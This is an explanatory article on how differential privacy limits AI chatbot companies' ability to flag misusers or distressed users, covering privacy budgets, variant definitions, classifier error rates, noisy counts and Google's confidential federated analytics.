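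At ε = 6.8, though, a single output can multiply an observer's odds of being right about someone by about 900, which can raise a 1% suspicion to 90%. At 9.1, the factor is about 9,000, and the same suspicion can rise to 99%. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) suggests that data holders decide how large an increase in an adversary's odds they can tolerate, and derive ε from that. In its illustrative rule, the tolerable increase is a factor of 2 for an adversary whose initial odds do not depend on whether the person took part, and it never exceeds a factor of 10.

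The privacy budget ε applies equally to all of a user's secrets, so a budget large enough to expose fraud would also permit an output that exposed an innocent user's illness or pregnancy with the same confidence. The company can build its system to output only alerts about fraud, and most innocent users would then lose little privacy. But their protection would come from the classifier's narrow purpose and the rules for staff, and it would be nearly as good without the noise.

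One defence of large privacy budgets is that real attackers are weaker than the theory assumes. In theory, an ε above 7 lets an attacker tell whether someone's record was in a dataset more than 99% of the time. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* cites work by Lowy and colleagues showing that such values can still stop existing attacks, because real attackers don't know nearly all of the data. This is a reasonable argument about outsiders studying a trained model, but it doesn't apply to an alert, which the company computes from the transcripts themselves. A system that catches 90% of misusers with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless users is, by design, a successful attack on their privacy.

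The US Census Bureau has a better defence, which is that most releases spread a large privacy budget over many statistics, so one person's data rarely cause anything close to the maximum privacy loss. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* calculates how well an attacker could detect a change to one person's record from the noisy figures behind the 2020 redistricting data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker would detect the change at most 70% of the time if the limit is calculated from the total budget alone, and at most 49% of the time if it is calculated by simulating the noise the bureau added. The first limit is higher because it must also hold for a mechanism that spends its whole budget on exposing one target.

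An alert concentrates its privacy budget on one question about one person, and it is most useful when the privacy loss comes as close as possible to the limit set by ε. A large ε may be defensible for population statistics designed to keep the typical loss low, but that defense doesn't apply to an alert, which is meant to produce the worst-case loss.

Some specialists distrust large budgets even for statistics. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, a 2025 critique of privacy guarantees, argues that once ε is large, data holders have to check by experiment whether people are still protected, and notes that some applications have used values above 50. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes a warning from the developers of differential privacy that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre", a description that would fit an alert system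 advertised as differentially private at ε = 9.

### Responses that only the user sees

The limit applies to outputs that someone other than the user can see. A variant called joint differential privacy, which *On Differentially Private Online Predictions* (2023) uses, covers systems that return a separate result to each person. Changing one person's data may completely alter that person's own result, but it must have very little effect on everyone else's.

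Under this variant, a chatbot could always respond to a user's suicidal message with a helpline number, without adding noise. It could also end a conversation about planning an attack. Both responses depend on one person's words, but they reveal nothing new to that person. If the company also keeps a log of who received the helpline number, and staff can read it, the limit applies to the log as it does to any other alert.

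Adding noise to a detector's training, rather than to its alerts, can make it easier to single people out. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) adds noise while training a model, which keeps the model from fitting rare examples closely. The model then predicts unusual records badly, so they stand out more. The privacy guarantee covers the people whose data trained the model, not the user whose chats it later scores.

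## Can the guarantee be loosened for misusers and kept for everyone else?

Some definitions of privacy keep the guarantee for innocent people and drop it for the people an investigator wants to find. These definitions avoid the limit on detecting a single user, but they require someone to tell misusers from everyone else. An innocent person mistaken for a misuser loses the protection. Joint differential privacy, the variant mentioned earlier, doesn't require this judgment because it lets software react fully to each user as long as nobody else sees the reaction.

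### Protected and targeted people

*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides a population into a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection, and a protected group, which is everyone else. An investigator already has a record of who has been in contact with whom, which is the private data, but doesn't know which group each person belongs to. Finding out requires an investigation, such as intercepting emails or testing a blood sample, and the budget covers only a limited number of these.

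Their guarantee, protected differential privacy, keeps the usual inequality but changes which datasets count as neighbours. Two networks are neighbours only if they have the same targets and the same protected people, and differ only in the contacts of one protected person. The output may therefore reveal who is a target and depend heavily on contacts between targets, but it can depend only slightly on any one protected person's contacts.

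Those contacts can leak even if the investigator acts only against the guilty. AAU's *Researchers Balance Privacy/Security in Network Analysis* gives the example of Betty, who lives in a small town. Her relative Charles is a doctor, and she is a patient of Alice, a specialist in a rare disease. Investigators who suspect Charles of insurance fraud follow his contacts through Betty to Alice's practice, where they find the same fraud. If they arrest both doctors, the neighbours may work out that Betty was the link and that she has the disease.

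The search algorithm adds noise only where it could follow such a link. Suppose a chatbot company has confirmed that one account belongs to a fraud ring, and can connect accounts that share a device or a payment card. It investigates every account connected to the known member, then every account connected to any new member it confirms, until there are no more accounts to investigate. This stage needs no noise because the company names only confirmed members, and which ones it reaches depends only on the connections among members.

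To find a separate ring, the company scores every remaining account by its closeness to the known members, for instance by counting shared connections. It adds Laplace noise to each score and investigates accounts in order of their noisy scores until it confirms another member. The company may reach the second ring through an innocent user, such as a bookkeeper who works for people in both rings. The noise gives her deniability, because the company might have found the second ring without her. Each ring after the first adds ε to the total privacy loss, so finding k separate rings gives a total loss of (k − 1)ε, no matter how many accounts the company investigates or how many members it finds.

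Kearns and colleagues tested the algorithm on 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together, and on 956,043 scientific authors, linked by co-authorship. Neither network has real targets, so they created some by simulating an infection that spread from person to person and then making some of the infected immune. They used noise with a scale of 20 shared contacts, which gives an ε of 0.05 for each new group.

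When one group of targets was much larger than the rest, the private search found nearly as many targets as an exact search with the same budget. The factor by which a protected person's risk could rise, e^ε, levelled off at about 1.17, which corresponds to roughly three groups beyond the first. The private search fell further behind when the groups were closer in size, and both searches found few targets when all the groups were small. The risk factor stayed below 2 in all of these cases. Someone who plans an attack alone is a group of one, so the method suits fraud rings much better than lone attackers.

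The guarantee also leaves a lot of privacy unprotected. Kearns and colleagues assume investigations are secret and never wrong, and they acknowledge even a secret investigation is an intrusion. Adding more noise hides people's contacts better but leads to more investigations of innocent people. In Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that collecting the network is also intrusive, and that an agency with a privacy-preserving algorithm might not use it.

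### Records that a policy marks as sensitive

One-sided differential privacy protects records instead of contacts. Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, start with a policy, a rule that labels every record as sensitive or non-sensitive. For any dataset D that contains a sensitive record, let D′ be the same dataset with that record replaced by any other. The guarantee is

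Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Ordinary differential privacy also requires the inequality to hold with D and D′ swapped. One-sided privacy requires this only if the replacement record is sensitive too. It therefore allows outputs that are possible for a non-sensitive record but impossible for a sensitive one, such as an accurate alert.

The simplest mechanism withholds every sensitive record and releases each non-sensitive one unaltered with probability 1 − e^−ε, which is 63% at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.1. If a chatbot company treats only conversations about committing fraud as non-sensitive, and its classifier is perfect, staff at ε = 1 see 63% of those conversations and no others. Under ordinary differential privacy, the same ε lets them catch at most 0.27% of misusers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

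The mechanism withholds the other 37% to prevent what Doudalis and colleagues call an exclusion attack. In their example, a smart building shows everyone's location except when they are in the smokers' lounge, so a missing location reveals that someone is there. If the system also withholds some ordinary locations at random, a location is at most e^ε times as likely to be missing for someone in the lounge as for someone elsewhere.

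Random withholding makes little sense for fraud alerts. If staff hear nothing about Anna, they learn only that she is probably not a fraudster, and she has little reason to hide that. To keep staff from learning it, the company would miss 37% of fraudulent conversations. Random withholding is more useful when a company shows contractors ordinary conversations and holds back those about health, because a gap in someone's history could otherwise suggest an illness.

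One-sided privacy can preserve much of the data's value. Doudalis and colleagues used Wi-Fi records from a university building, with 585,000 daily trajectories of about 16,000 people. Classifiers trained on the released sample were nearly as accurate as those trained without privacy protection, while a differentially private classifier was about as accurate as one that didn't use the data at all.

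### Protection for whatever looks normal

A company looking for new kinds of misuse may not be able to write a policy in advance. It may instead look for conversations unlike the others, but whether a conversation stands out depends on what other people wrote. Asif and colleagues, whose lower bound on errors appeared earlier, point out that a list of the normal records would therefore leak information about everyone else's data. They propose a definition called sensitive privacy, which uses the dataset itself to determine who deserves protection.

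In this approach, a record is anomalous if at most β records, counting itself, lie within distance r of it. A record is sensitive if it is normal, or if adding or removing up to k records would make it normal. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one sensitive record, and the usual differential privacy inequality holds between neighbours. Anomalous records keep some privacy, but the further they are from normal, the less they have.

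To decide whether a record is anomalous, the mechanism calculates a number λ such that at least λ changes to sensitive records would be needed to reverse the correct answer. It then gives the wrong answer with probability

e^(−ε(λ − 1)) / (1 + e^ε)

Suppose a company maps conversations so that similar ones are close together, and sets β at 100 and k at 10. One unusual conversation has 20 conversations within distance r, including itself. Its λ is then 72, so at ε = 0.1 the mechanism misjudges it 0.04% of the time. Under ordinary differential privacy, λ would be 1, because removing the conversation itself would reverse the answer. The mechanism would then misjudge it 47.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

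Asif and colleagues compared their mechanism with the best differentially private one on several datasets, including these four. All the figures are for ε = 0.1:

| Dataset | Records | Anomalies found, differential privacy | Anomalies found, sensitive privacy | Correct flags, sensitive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 284,807 | 52.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Truck failures | 60,000 | 52.6% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
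| Mammography | 11,183 | 52.5% | 99.8% | 20.0% |
| Thyroid disease | 3,772 | 52.5% | 89.9% | 31.0% |

In the mammography data, four out of five flags were wrong. Normal records keep the full guarantee, so the mechanism has to make mistakes about them, and in small datasets these mistakes can outnumber the real anomalies.

Asif and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched their definition of an anomaly, whether or not the transaction was fraudulent. The 99.7% therefore means that the mechanism found nearly all the isolated transactions, not nearly all the fraudulent ones.

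For a chatbot company, the difference between unusual and harmful is a serious problem. Someone who writes in a rare language or asks about a rare disease may have few neighbours on the map, and would lose protection without doing anything wrong. Thousands of people asking for the same phishing email would be one another's neighbours, so they would count as normal and keep the full guarantee. *DPOAD* (2022) has the same problem. In its setting, data owners send noisy data to outside analysts and use the analysts' feedback to lower the privacy of anomalies, regardless of why those records are unusual.

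### Who decides that someone is a misuser?

A novelist might use a chatbot to help write a thriller. Her character plans to attack a courthouse, and she asks how he would choose an entrance and what he would notice about the guards. A classifier labels the conversation as attack planning.

One-sided privacy protects only what the policy marks as sensitive, and the policy has marked her draft as non-sensitive, so she loses that protection. At ε = 1, her transcript has a 63% chance of reaching staff, which doesn't breach the guarantee.

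Even an accurate classifier can expose more innocent users than misusers. Suppose 100 of a million users are planning violence, and the classifier flags all of them along with 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 innocent people. If each has one flagged conversation and staff receive about 63% of those conversations, they see about 63 real plans and 632 innocent transcripts. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but 91% of the people exposed are those it was meant to protect.

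The labels Doudalis and colleagues consider come mostly from laws, such as those protecting children's records, or from people's own choices about sharing their data, rather than from a classifier. Someone who agrees to share a record has accepted the consequences, but the novelist never agreed to be misclassified. Consent can't replace the classifier, because any sensible fraudster would opt out of sharing.

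Kearns and colleagues have a stronger answer. In their model, suspicion only moves someone up the queue for an investigation, and the algorithm lists only people whose status the investigation has confirmed. A reviewer would read the rest of the novelist's conversation, find chapters one to eleven, and dismiss the flag. This resembles the human review that OpenAI and Anthropic already use before referring someone to the police. It would keep her name off the list, but a stranger would still have read her unpublished novel. It also depends on the reviewer getting the answer right, which Kearns and colleagues assume in their mathematics.

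That assumption is hard to remove for conversations, because a chatbot transcript is both the private data and the main evidence of misuse. In the social network, the private data are a person's contacts, and a separate investigation determines whether that person is a target.

If a company applied protected differential privacy to transcripts anyway, a system that read every conversation and named exactly the real misusers would satisfy the definition at ε = 0. Replacing an innocent user's chats with any other innocent chats would not change the list. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the social network study, notes that investigating everyone gives perfect privacy in this sense, but that checking an entire population may be too expensive and hard to defend. AI companies' classifiers already scan conversations on a large scale,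 and the definition would not limit that scanning.

The definition is very hard to meet if the system makes mistakes. The inequality must hold between any two things an innocent user might have typed, so the chance of wrongly naming the novelist can be at most e^ε times the chance of naming her if she had asked only for soup recipes. If soup recipes lead to a false report once in a million times, then at ε = 1 the courthouse chapter can lead to one at most 2.7 times in a million. Adding enough noise to meet this limit would also hide real misusers. Meeting it without hiding them requires a detector that almost never confuses fiction with planning, and building one is the hardest part of the problem.

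Kearns and colleagues left open whether a rigorous guarantee is possible when a person's status depends on their private data. Asif and colleagues say sensitive privacy solves this problem. It does so for anomalies, which a formula can define, but the number of similar conversations doesn't determine whether someone intends to attack a courthouse. Under sensitive privacy, the novelist's protection would depend on how many other people were writing similar thrillers that month.

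Raising the margin k keeps more borderline records in the protected group, and the mechanism still performed reasonably well when Asif and colleagues set k at 10%, 20% and 30% of β. But once k exceeds β, every record is sensitive and the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy, with the same poor detection. A company's choice of k determines how many unusual people it exposes, and those people may not have misused the chatbot.

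The label also needs a specific definition, which no algorithm can supply. Mathematically, a rule written to target terrorism would work just as well for political dissent. As AAU notes, the work on protected groups can't determine which traits should make someone a target.

### Reactions that nobody else sees

Joint differential privacy avoids the problem of labels by protecting every user's data from everyone except that user. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced it for software that recommends an action to each player in a large game. A good recommendation must depend on the player's own preferences, so ordinary differential privacy would make the recommendations useless. The paper therefore applies the inequality only to what the other players see.

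Let M(D)₋ᵢ be everything the system shows to people other than user i, and let D and D′ differ only in that user's data. For every set S of things the others might see,

Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ

The guarantee holds even if all the other users pool what they have seen, unless user i makes their own result public.

*Jointly Private Convex Programming* (2014) describes a common way to meet this definition, called the billboard model. The system first computes an output from everyone's data with ordinary differential privacy, which makes the output safe to post on a public billboard. It then computes each user's result from that output and the user's own data, without adding more noise.

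A chatbot company could use this method to decide when to show someone a crisis line's number. It would add noise as it learned from many conversations which patterns of wording tend to come before a crisis. The software would then compare Anna's messages with those patterns and show her the number if they matched. The patterns barely depend on Anna, and only she sees the number, so showing it adds nothing to ε. A refusal that appears only on her screen also adds nothing.

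An alert to staff is different, even if it comes from the same classifier, because the earlier limit on detection depends on who receives the result. Staff count as "everyone else", so the limit applies in full.

The interventions that companies use now differ in whether they reveal a user's information to anyone else. Software can warn a user, end a chat or pause an account after repeated violations without telling anyone else, provided that staff can't read the record of these events. Alerting a parent, sending a case to a reviewer and reporting a user to the police all give the user's information to someone else. Some automatic measures can also do this by accident. For example, if a user's account belongs to a shared company workspace, their employer may be able to see that it was paused.

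Mistakes also do less harm under this arrangement. If the chatbot wrongly refuses to help with the courthouse scene, the novelist can explain the plot, rephrase her question or write the scene herself, and no stranger has read her draft. A real attacker can do the same, or switch to another chatbot. Joint differential privacy lets a company refuse the attacker's request, but it doesn't let the company send the courthouse a reliable warning.

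## How accurately can it count users who show misuse or distress?

Counting users is much easier under differential privacy than identifying one of them. At ε = 1, the noise in a count of 1,500 distressed users is usually 3 or less, while mistakes by the classifier that labels their conversations can shift the count by hundreds. The noise becomes a problem when the group is small or when a company wants many breakdowns of the same data.

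The best-known counts of this kind are OpenAI's estimates from October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave no margins of error and warned that the estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

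Newer figures are hard to find. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no new rate of distress. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure, which works out at about 1.35 million people a week. Outside researchers cannot supply a newer rate. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that people had chosen to report, because no surveillance data were available, and such accounts cannot show how common the harm is.

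Anthropic found a severe potential for Claude to distort a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to the news site The Decoder. That figure counts conversations, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's share of users. The unit makes a large difference. OpenAI found suicidal signs in 0.05% of messages, a third of the share of users, even though the message figure also includes implicit signs.

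### Noise, sampling and a fallible classifier

Suppose a company picks 1,000,000 of its weekly users at random, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) actually show signs of suicidal planning. Even with a perfect classifier, the count would have two sources of error. The number of cases would vary between random samples of a million users, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.9985), or about 39. The Laplace noise at a user-level ε of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4. These errors are independent, so their variances add, and the noise raises the total standard deviation from 38.70 to 38.73.

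The company could eliminate the sampling error by scanning everyone. With 1.35 million cases among 900 million users, the noise would still have a standard deviation of 1.4.

Real classifiers make mistakes. Say this one catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users. It finds 1,350 of the 1,500 cases and adds about 1,000 false ones, for a total of about 2,350. The count is about 850 too high, an error about 600 times the standard deviation of the privacy noise.

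Only 57% of the flagged users are real cases, even though the classifier correctly clears 99.9% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged users who are real cases falls as the condition gets rarer. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for psychosis and mania, the same classifier would flag 630 real cases and 1,000 false ones. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

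Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues measured such errors in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), using real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones a language model had flagged, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. It correctly left 99.2% of those 594 unflagged, but only six of its 11 flags were correct.

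The rule for what counts as a flag can matter just as much. Stamatis and colleagues ran the model four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. It flagged 576 of them at least once but only 258 at least three times. A company could more than halve its published rate of distress by requiring three flags instead of one.

### Correcting the count

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the total. Let N be the number of users, T the number of real cases, s the share of real cases the classifier catches and f its false positive rate. The number of flagged users, F, is then about s·T + f·(N − T), which gives

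T ≈ (F − f·N) / (s − f)

In the example, the corrected count is (2,350 − 1,000) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 1,500. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Applying it to the noisy total is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. It raises the standard deviation of the noise only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.6.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the false positive rate were 0.15%, the classifier would flag about 2,850 users, and a company that still assumed a rate of 0.1% would estimate more than 2,000 cases. It also matters whether a published figure has been corrected, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention a correction. If the classifier in this example flagged 0.15% of users, the true share would be about 0.06%.

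Reviewers would have to check about 800,000 harmless users to reduce the uncertainty from the false positive rate to the size of the sampling error. From their 594 harmless conversations, Stamatis and colleagues could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was between 0.3% and 1.9%. Among a million users, that would mean 3,000 to 19,000 false flags, which would outnumber 1,500 real cases even at the low end.

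Checking only flagged users takes far less work. If reviewers read the chats of 1,000 users picked at random from the 2,350 flagged, and confirm 575 of the flags, the company can estimate that about 1,350 of all the flags are correct, with a standard deviation of about 28.

Missed cases are harder to count. The example has 150 among nearly a million unflagged users, so a team that checked 10,000 of those users would expect to find one or two. Stamatis and colleagues had only six real cases to work with, and their 95% range for the share the model catches runs from 54% to 100%. Across that range, if 1,350 cases were confirmed, the real total could be anywhere from 1,350 to about 2,500.

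Some users are also hard to recognise. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours to describe thoughts of self-harm and how strong they were. Ash's safety classifier didn't flag later messages that used only the code.

Tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents also suggest that the system misses cases, though they don't give a rate. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests may have finished before then. The testers' organisation answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Either way, software might count a conversation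 as distressed without alerting a parent.

The reviewers' results come from real users' data, so the company has to add noise to them too. One user can change the number of confirmed cases by at most 1, so the noise is again tiny, but releasing this number uses a second share of the privacy budget.

### Small groups and many tables

If a small country has 8,000 users and 12 of them show signs of suicidal planning, the count released at ε = 1 will be between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time. That is an error of up to 25%, compared with 0.2% for a count of 1,500.

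Even this may be tolerable. If the company wants to estimate the underlying risk in that country, rather than count one week's cases, a count of 12 already has a standard deviation of about 3.5 from chance alone. The classifier from the earlier example would add eight false alarms. OpenAI already publishes some exact counts of similar size, such as the 28 emergency requests mentioned earlier. With noise at ε = 1, the published figure would probably have been between 25 and 31.

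Sharing the budget does more damage. A single table of cases by country costs only ε = 1, because each user appears in one row. But the company will probably want tables by age, language and subscription type as well, and each user appears once in every table. If all of them have to fit within a total ε of 1, the noise in each grows with their number:

| Tables sharing ε = 1 | ε for each table | Each count is within this distance of the truth, 95% of the time | Error relative to 1,500 cases | Error relative to 12 cases |
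|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 1% | 125% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 60 | 4% | 500% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 300 | 20% | 2,500% |

With 20 tables, a large country's total is still usable, but the small country's might come out as 50 or −30. Repeating the tables every week would divide the privacy budget further.

OpenAI's three categories of distress triple the noise, because one user can show signs of all three. With twenty tables for each category, one person can change 60 counts, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 85. Noise drawn from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the number of counts one person can change. At a δ of one in a billion, using it would lower the standard deviation to about 50, which is still far too large for a count of 12.

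The company could instead publish one table broken down by country, age and language together, and let readers add up the rows they need. The noise in each row would have a standard deviation of only 1.4, but it accumulates when rows are added, so the noise in a total over 200 rows would have a standard deviation of about 20. The designers of the release therefore have to decide in advance whether small groups or overall totals matter more.

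Another way to reduce the noise, to a third, is to count each user in only one category of distress, but a user with signs of both psychosis and suicidal planning is then missing from one of the totals. The Google system that Cheu and colleagues describe can set such caps automatically. It estimates how many categories each upload falls into and sets the cap at the 83rd percentile. In a table of distress where nearly everyone belongs under "none", the cap would be one category, so the system would undercount people with several problems.

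Even choosing the cap can expose someone. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who mixes Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, arranged so that the 83rd percentile is her number of categories. The exact percentile would then reveal whether she belongs to an embarrassing category as well as a normal one. Their system therefore chooses the cap with a differentially private method, using a random part of the data that it leaves out of the final count.

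### When every phone adds its own noise

All these figures assume the central model. In the local model, the classifier would have to run on each user's phone, which would then randomise the classifier's answer before sending it. With randomised response at ε = 1, the phone would send the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27%.

Among the million users in the example, about 269,600 phones would then report a case, compared with about 268,900 if there were no real cases. The 1,500 real cases therefore add only about 700 to a number that varies by chance with a standard deviation of 443. Estimating the number of real cases requires scaling that difference up, which also scales up the error, to a standard deviation of about 960 users. The 95% margin of error is nearly 1,900 users either way, so the company couldn't distinguish a rate of 0.15% from zero.

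The local model is much more accurate for large populations, because its error grows only with the square root of the number of users. Among 900 million users, the standard deviation would be about 29,000, or roughly 2% of 1.35 million cases. That is accurate enough for a worldwide rate, and the error is probably smaller than the uncertainty about the classifier's own error rates. In the country with 8,000 users, though, the standard deviation would be 86 for a count of 12.

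Adding noise on the phone also rules out analysis by models too large to run there, as Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*. For a rare condition, a weaker classifier can easily distort the estimate more than the noise does.

### Google's provably private insights

Google has tried to get the accuracy of the central model without asking users to trust whoever runs it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a design meant to avoid both excessive noise on each device and reliance on an honest provider. Google first used the design to find new words that people type on its Android keyboard (Google Research, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). In October 2025, Google announced a version for studying how people use AI, called "provably private insights" (Lagzdin and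 Ramage, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, 2025).

The design depends on trusted execution environments, which recent AMD and Intel processors provide by encrypting the memory of a running program. The processor also produces cryptographic evidence that other computers can use to check which program is running. Users have to trust the chip maker, and Cheu and colleagues assume it doesn't collude with the company running the service.

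Google uses the system in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises recordings. The developers wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings. The process has four steps:

1. A phone whose owner has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone" selects some transcripts. It checks that the key service runs published code, then uploads the transcripts with the encryption and access policy described earlier.
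2. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, reads one upload inside a trusted execution environment and assigns it to a category. The program then resets the model completely, so nothing carries over to the next upload.
3. Other programs cap each upload's contribution, add up the categories and add noise. If the analysts haven't listed the categories in advance, the program also withholds those with too few uploads. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, slides for a talk in June 2026, gives the example of releasing "reminder" and "business meeting" but not "alien encounter".
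4. The key service records that the uploads have used up some of their permitted analyses. Only then does it allow the noisy histogram to leave the protected environment.

Outsiders can check the programs without Google's help by compiling the published source code and comparing the result with the fingerprints in the public log. The policy sets ε, δ and the number of times the system may analyse an upload.

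The policy doesn't fix the question that the language model answers. Analysts can change the prompt freely, because the noise covers each upload however the model labels it. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest asking whether the user is frustrated, and nothing in the design would stop an analyst from asking about suicidal planning or fraud. That makes the system flexible enough for monitoring, but outsiders who verify that Google gets only noisy totals still can't tell from the policy what those totals measure.

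According to Tandon, a batch can handle only up to about 100,000 inputs, using ordinary processors and the small Gemma model. If each input came from a different user, a rate of 0.15% would mean about 150 cases per batch. The sampling error would have a standard deviation of 12 cases, still far more than the noise added for privacy.

### A user or an upload?

Google's descriptions differ on whether the noise protects all of a user's data together or each upload separately. Lagzdin and Ramage say the Recorder results used "user-level ε = 1", and Tandon's slides use the same phrase. Cheu and colleagues, including Lagzdin and Ramage, wrote in the same month that the system treated each upload as a separate unit of protection.

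Both descriptions are correct if each user sends only one upload per histogram. Cheu and colleagues say that weekly protection for each user requires careful attention to when devices upload data. The publications establish ε = 1 per upload, but user-level protection depends on Recorder's upload schedule, which neither publication gives.

Someone who sent seven uploads to the same histogram would be protected only at ε = 7, which would allow a 1% suspicion about them to rise to 92%. Protecting that person at ε = 1 would take seven times the noise, with a standard deviation of about 10, which is small relative to a count of 1,500. Cheu and colleagues planned to have the system regroup uploads by user before adding noise, so that the guarantee would no longer depend on the upload schedule.

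### Leaks around the noise

An insider may be able to learn about individuals from the lengths of encrypted messages, without breaking the encryption or looking at the final histogram. Bell-Clark and colleagues, who all work at Google, demonstrate this with a table that counts people by app and phone type. Several machines each count part of the data and send an encrypted partial table to another machine, which combines the tables and adds the noise. The encryption hides the contents of each partial table but not its length.

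The insider gives one machine a set of fake uploads, all from Android phones, plus one upload from a real person. The partial table is 190 bytes long if that person uses Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes if they use it on an iPhone, because the table then needs a new row. If the table listed categories of distress instead of phone types, the same trick could reveal whether the software had labelled Anna suicidal, which the noise is supposed to prevent.

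Bell-Clark and colleagues closed this leak by padding each message with a random number of extra characters, drawn from a modified Laplace distribution. They also proposed a defence against a similar attack based on how much memory a program uses. They listed four other leaks as open research problems, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its memory. Exploiting most of these requires full control of the host machine, which the company that owns it has.

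The hardware also has weaknesses. Tandon's slides claim confidentiality but note that there are known attacks on current processors. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which extends the system to training models for Google's keyboard, also acknowledges limitations that affect the system's security guarantees. The mathematics of the noise is sound, but the noise protects users from Google only to the extent that the hardware is secure.

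If the hardware works perfectly, nobody can open the flagged transcripts to see which flags were right, so the company can't measure the classifier's errors in the usual way. Lagzdin and Ramage propose running a second language model inside the protected environment to judge the quality of Recorder's summaries. A second model could also check labels of distress, but someone would have to measure its errors too. The company could ask volunteers to let clinicians read their conversations, but people who agree may talk to a chatbot about suicide differently from people who would refuse.

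## Can it raise an alarm when misuse rises?

A company using differential privacy can detect a large rise in misuse, but the added noise hides small or local rises. Monitoring is harder than publishing a single figure because the company analyses many of the same users every day, and their privacy losses add up. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy techniques, describes time series as hard to release with user-level protection because the number of counts grows rapidly with time.

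### A year of daily counts

Suppose a company publishes the number of users its classifier flags for fraud each day, and wants a total ε of 1 for the year. One user could appear in all 365 counts, so under basic composition each count gets ε = 1/365, and the Laplace noise has a scale of 365. Each published count is then within about 1,100 users of the truth 95% of the time, compared with about 3 users if the company published only one count at ε = 1. If the classifier flags 1,500 users on an ordinary day, that number could rise by half without standing out from the noise.

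Gaussian (bell-curve) noise works much better here because, with a small δ, the privacy loss grows only with the square root of the number of answers, as Roth (2011) notes in *The Sparse Vector Technique*. At a δ of one in a billion, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of 124 users for the noise. An exact calculation of the privacy loss shows that 105 is enough, which puts each daily count within about 206 users of the truth 95% of the time.

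The company could reduce the error further by capping how often it counts each user. If it counts an account only on the first day the classifier flags it, one user can change only one of the 365 counts, and the error falls back to 3. But the company then has to keep a list of the accounts it has already counted, and it can't see when old offenders become active again. A cap of ten days per user would give an error of 30.

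### Running totals

Dwork, Naor and colleagues (*Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, 2010) and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) independently found a differentially private way to publish a running total of events. The increase over any period is the difference between the totals at its start and end.

The method adds up events in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, and adds noise once to each block's total. The total for the first 100 days is the sum of a 64-day block, a 32-day block and a 4-day block, and no running total during the year needs more than eight blocks. Each event falls into at most nine blocks over the year, so at ε = 1 the noise in each block has a scale of 9. Computer scientists call this the binary tree mechanism, because each block splits into two smaller ones.

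The simpler alternative is to add noise to each period's count and sum the results. These are the largest standard deviations of a running total over a year at ε = 1, if each user causes only one event:

| How often the company counts | Summing separate noisy counts | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 27 | 36 |
| Every hour | 132 | 71 |
| Every minute | 1,025 | 123 |

The tree is no help with daily counts, but it becomes valuable when a company wants to react within minutes.

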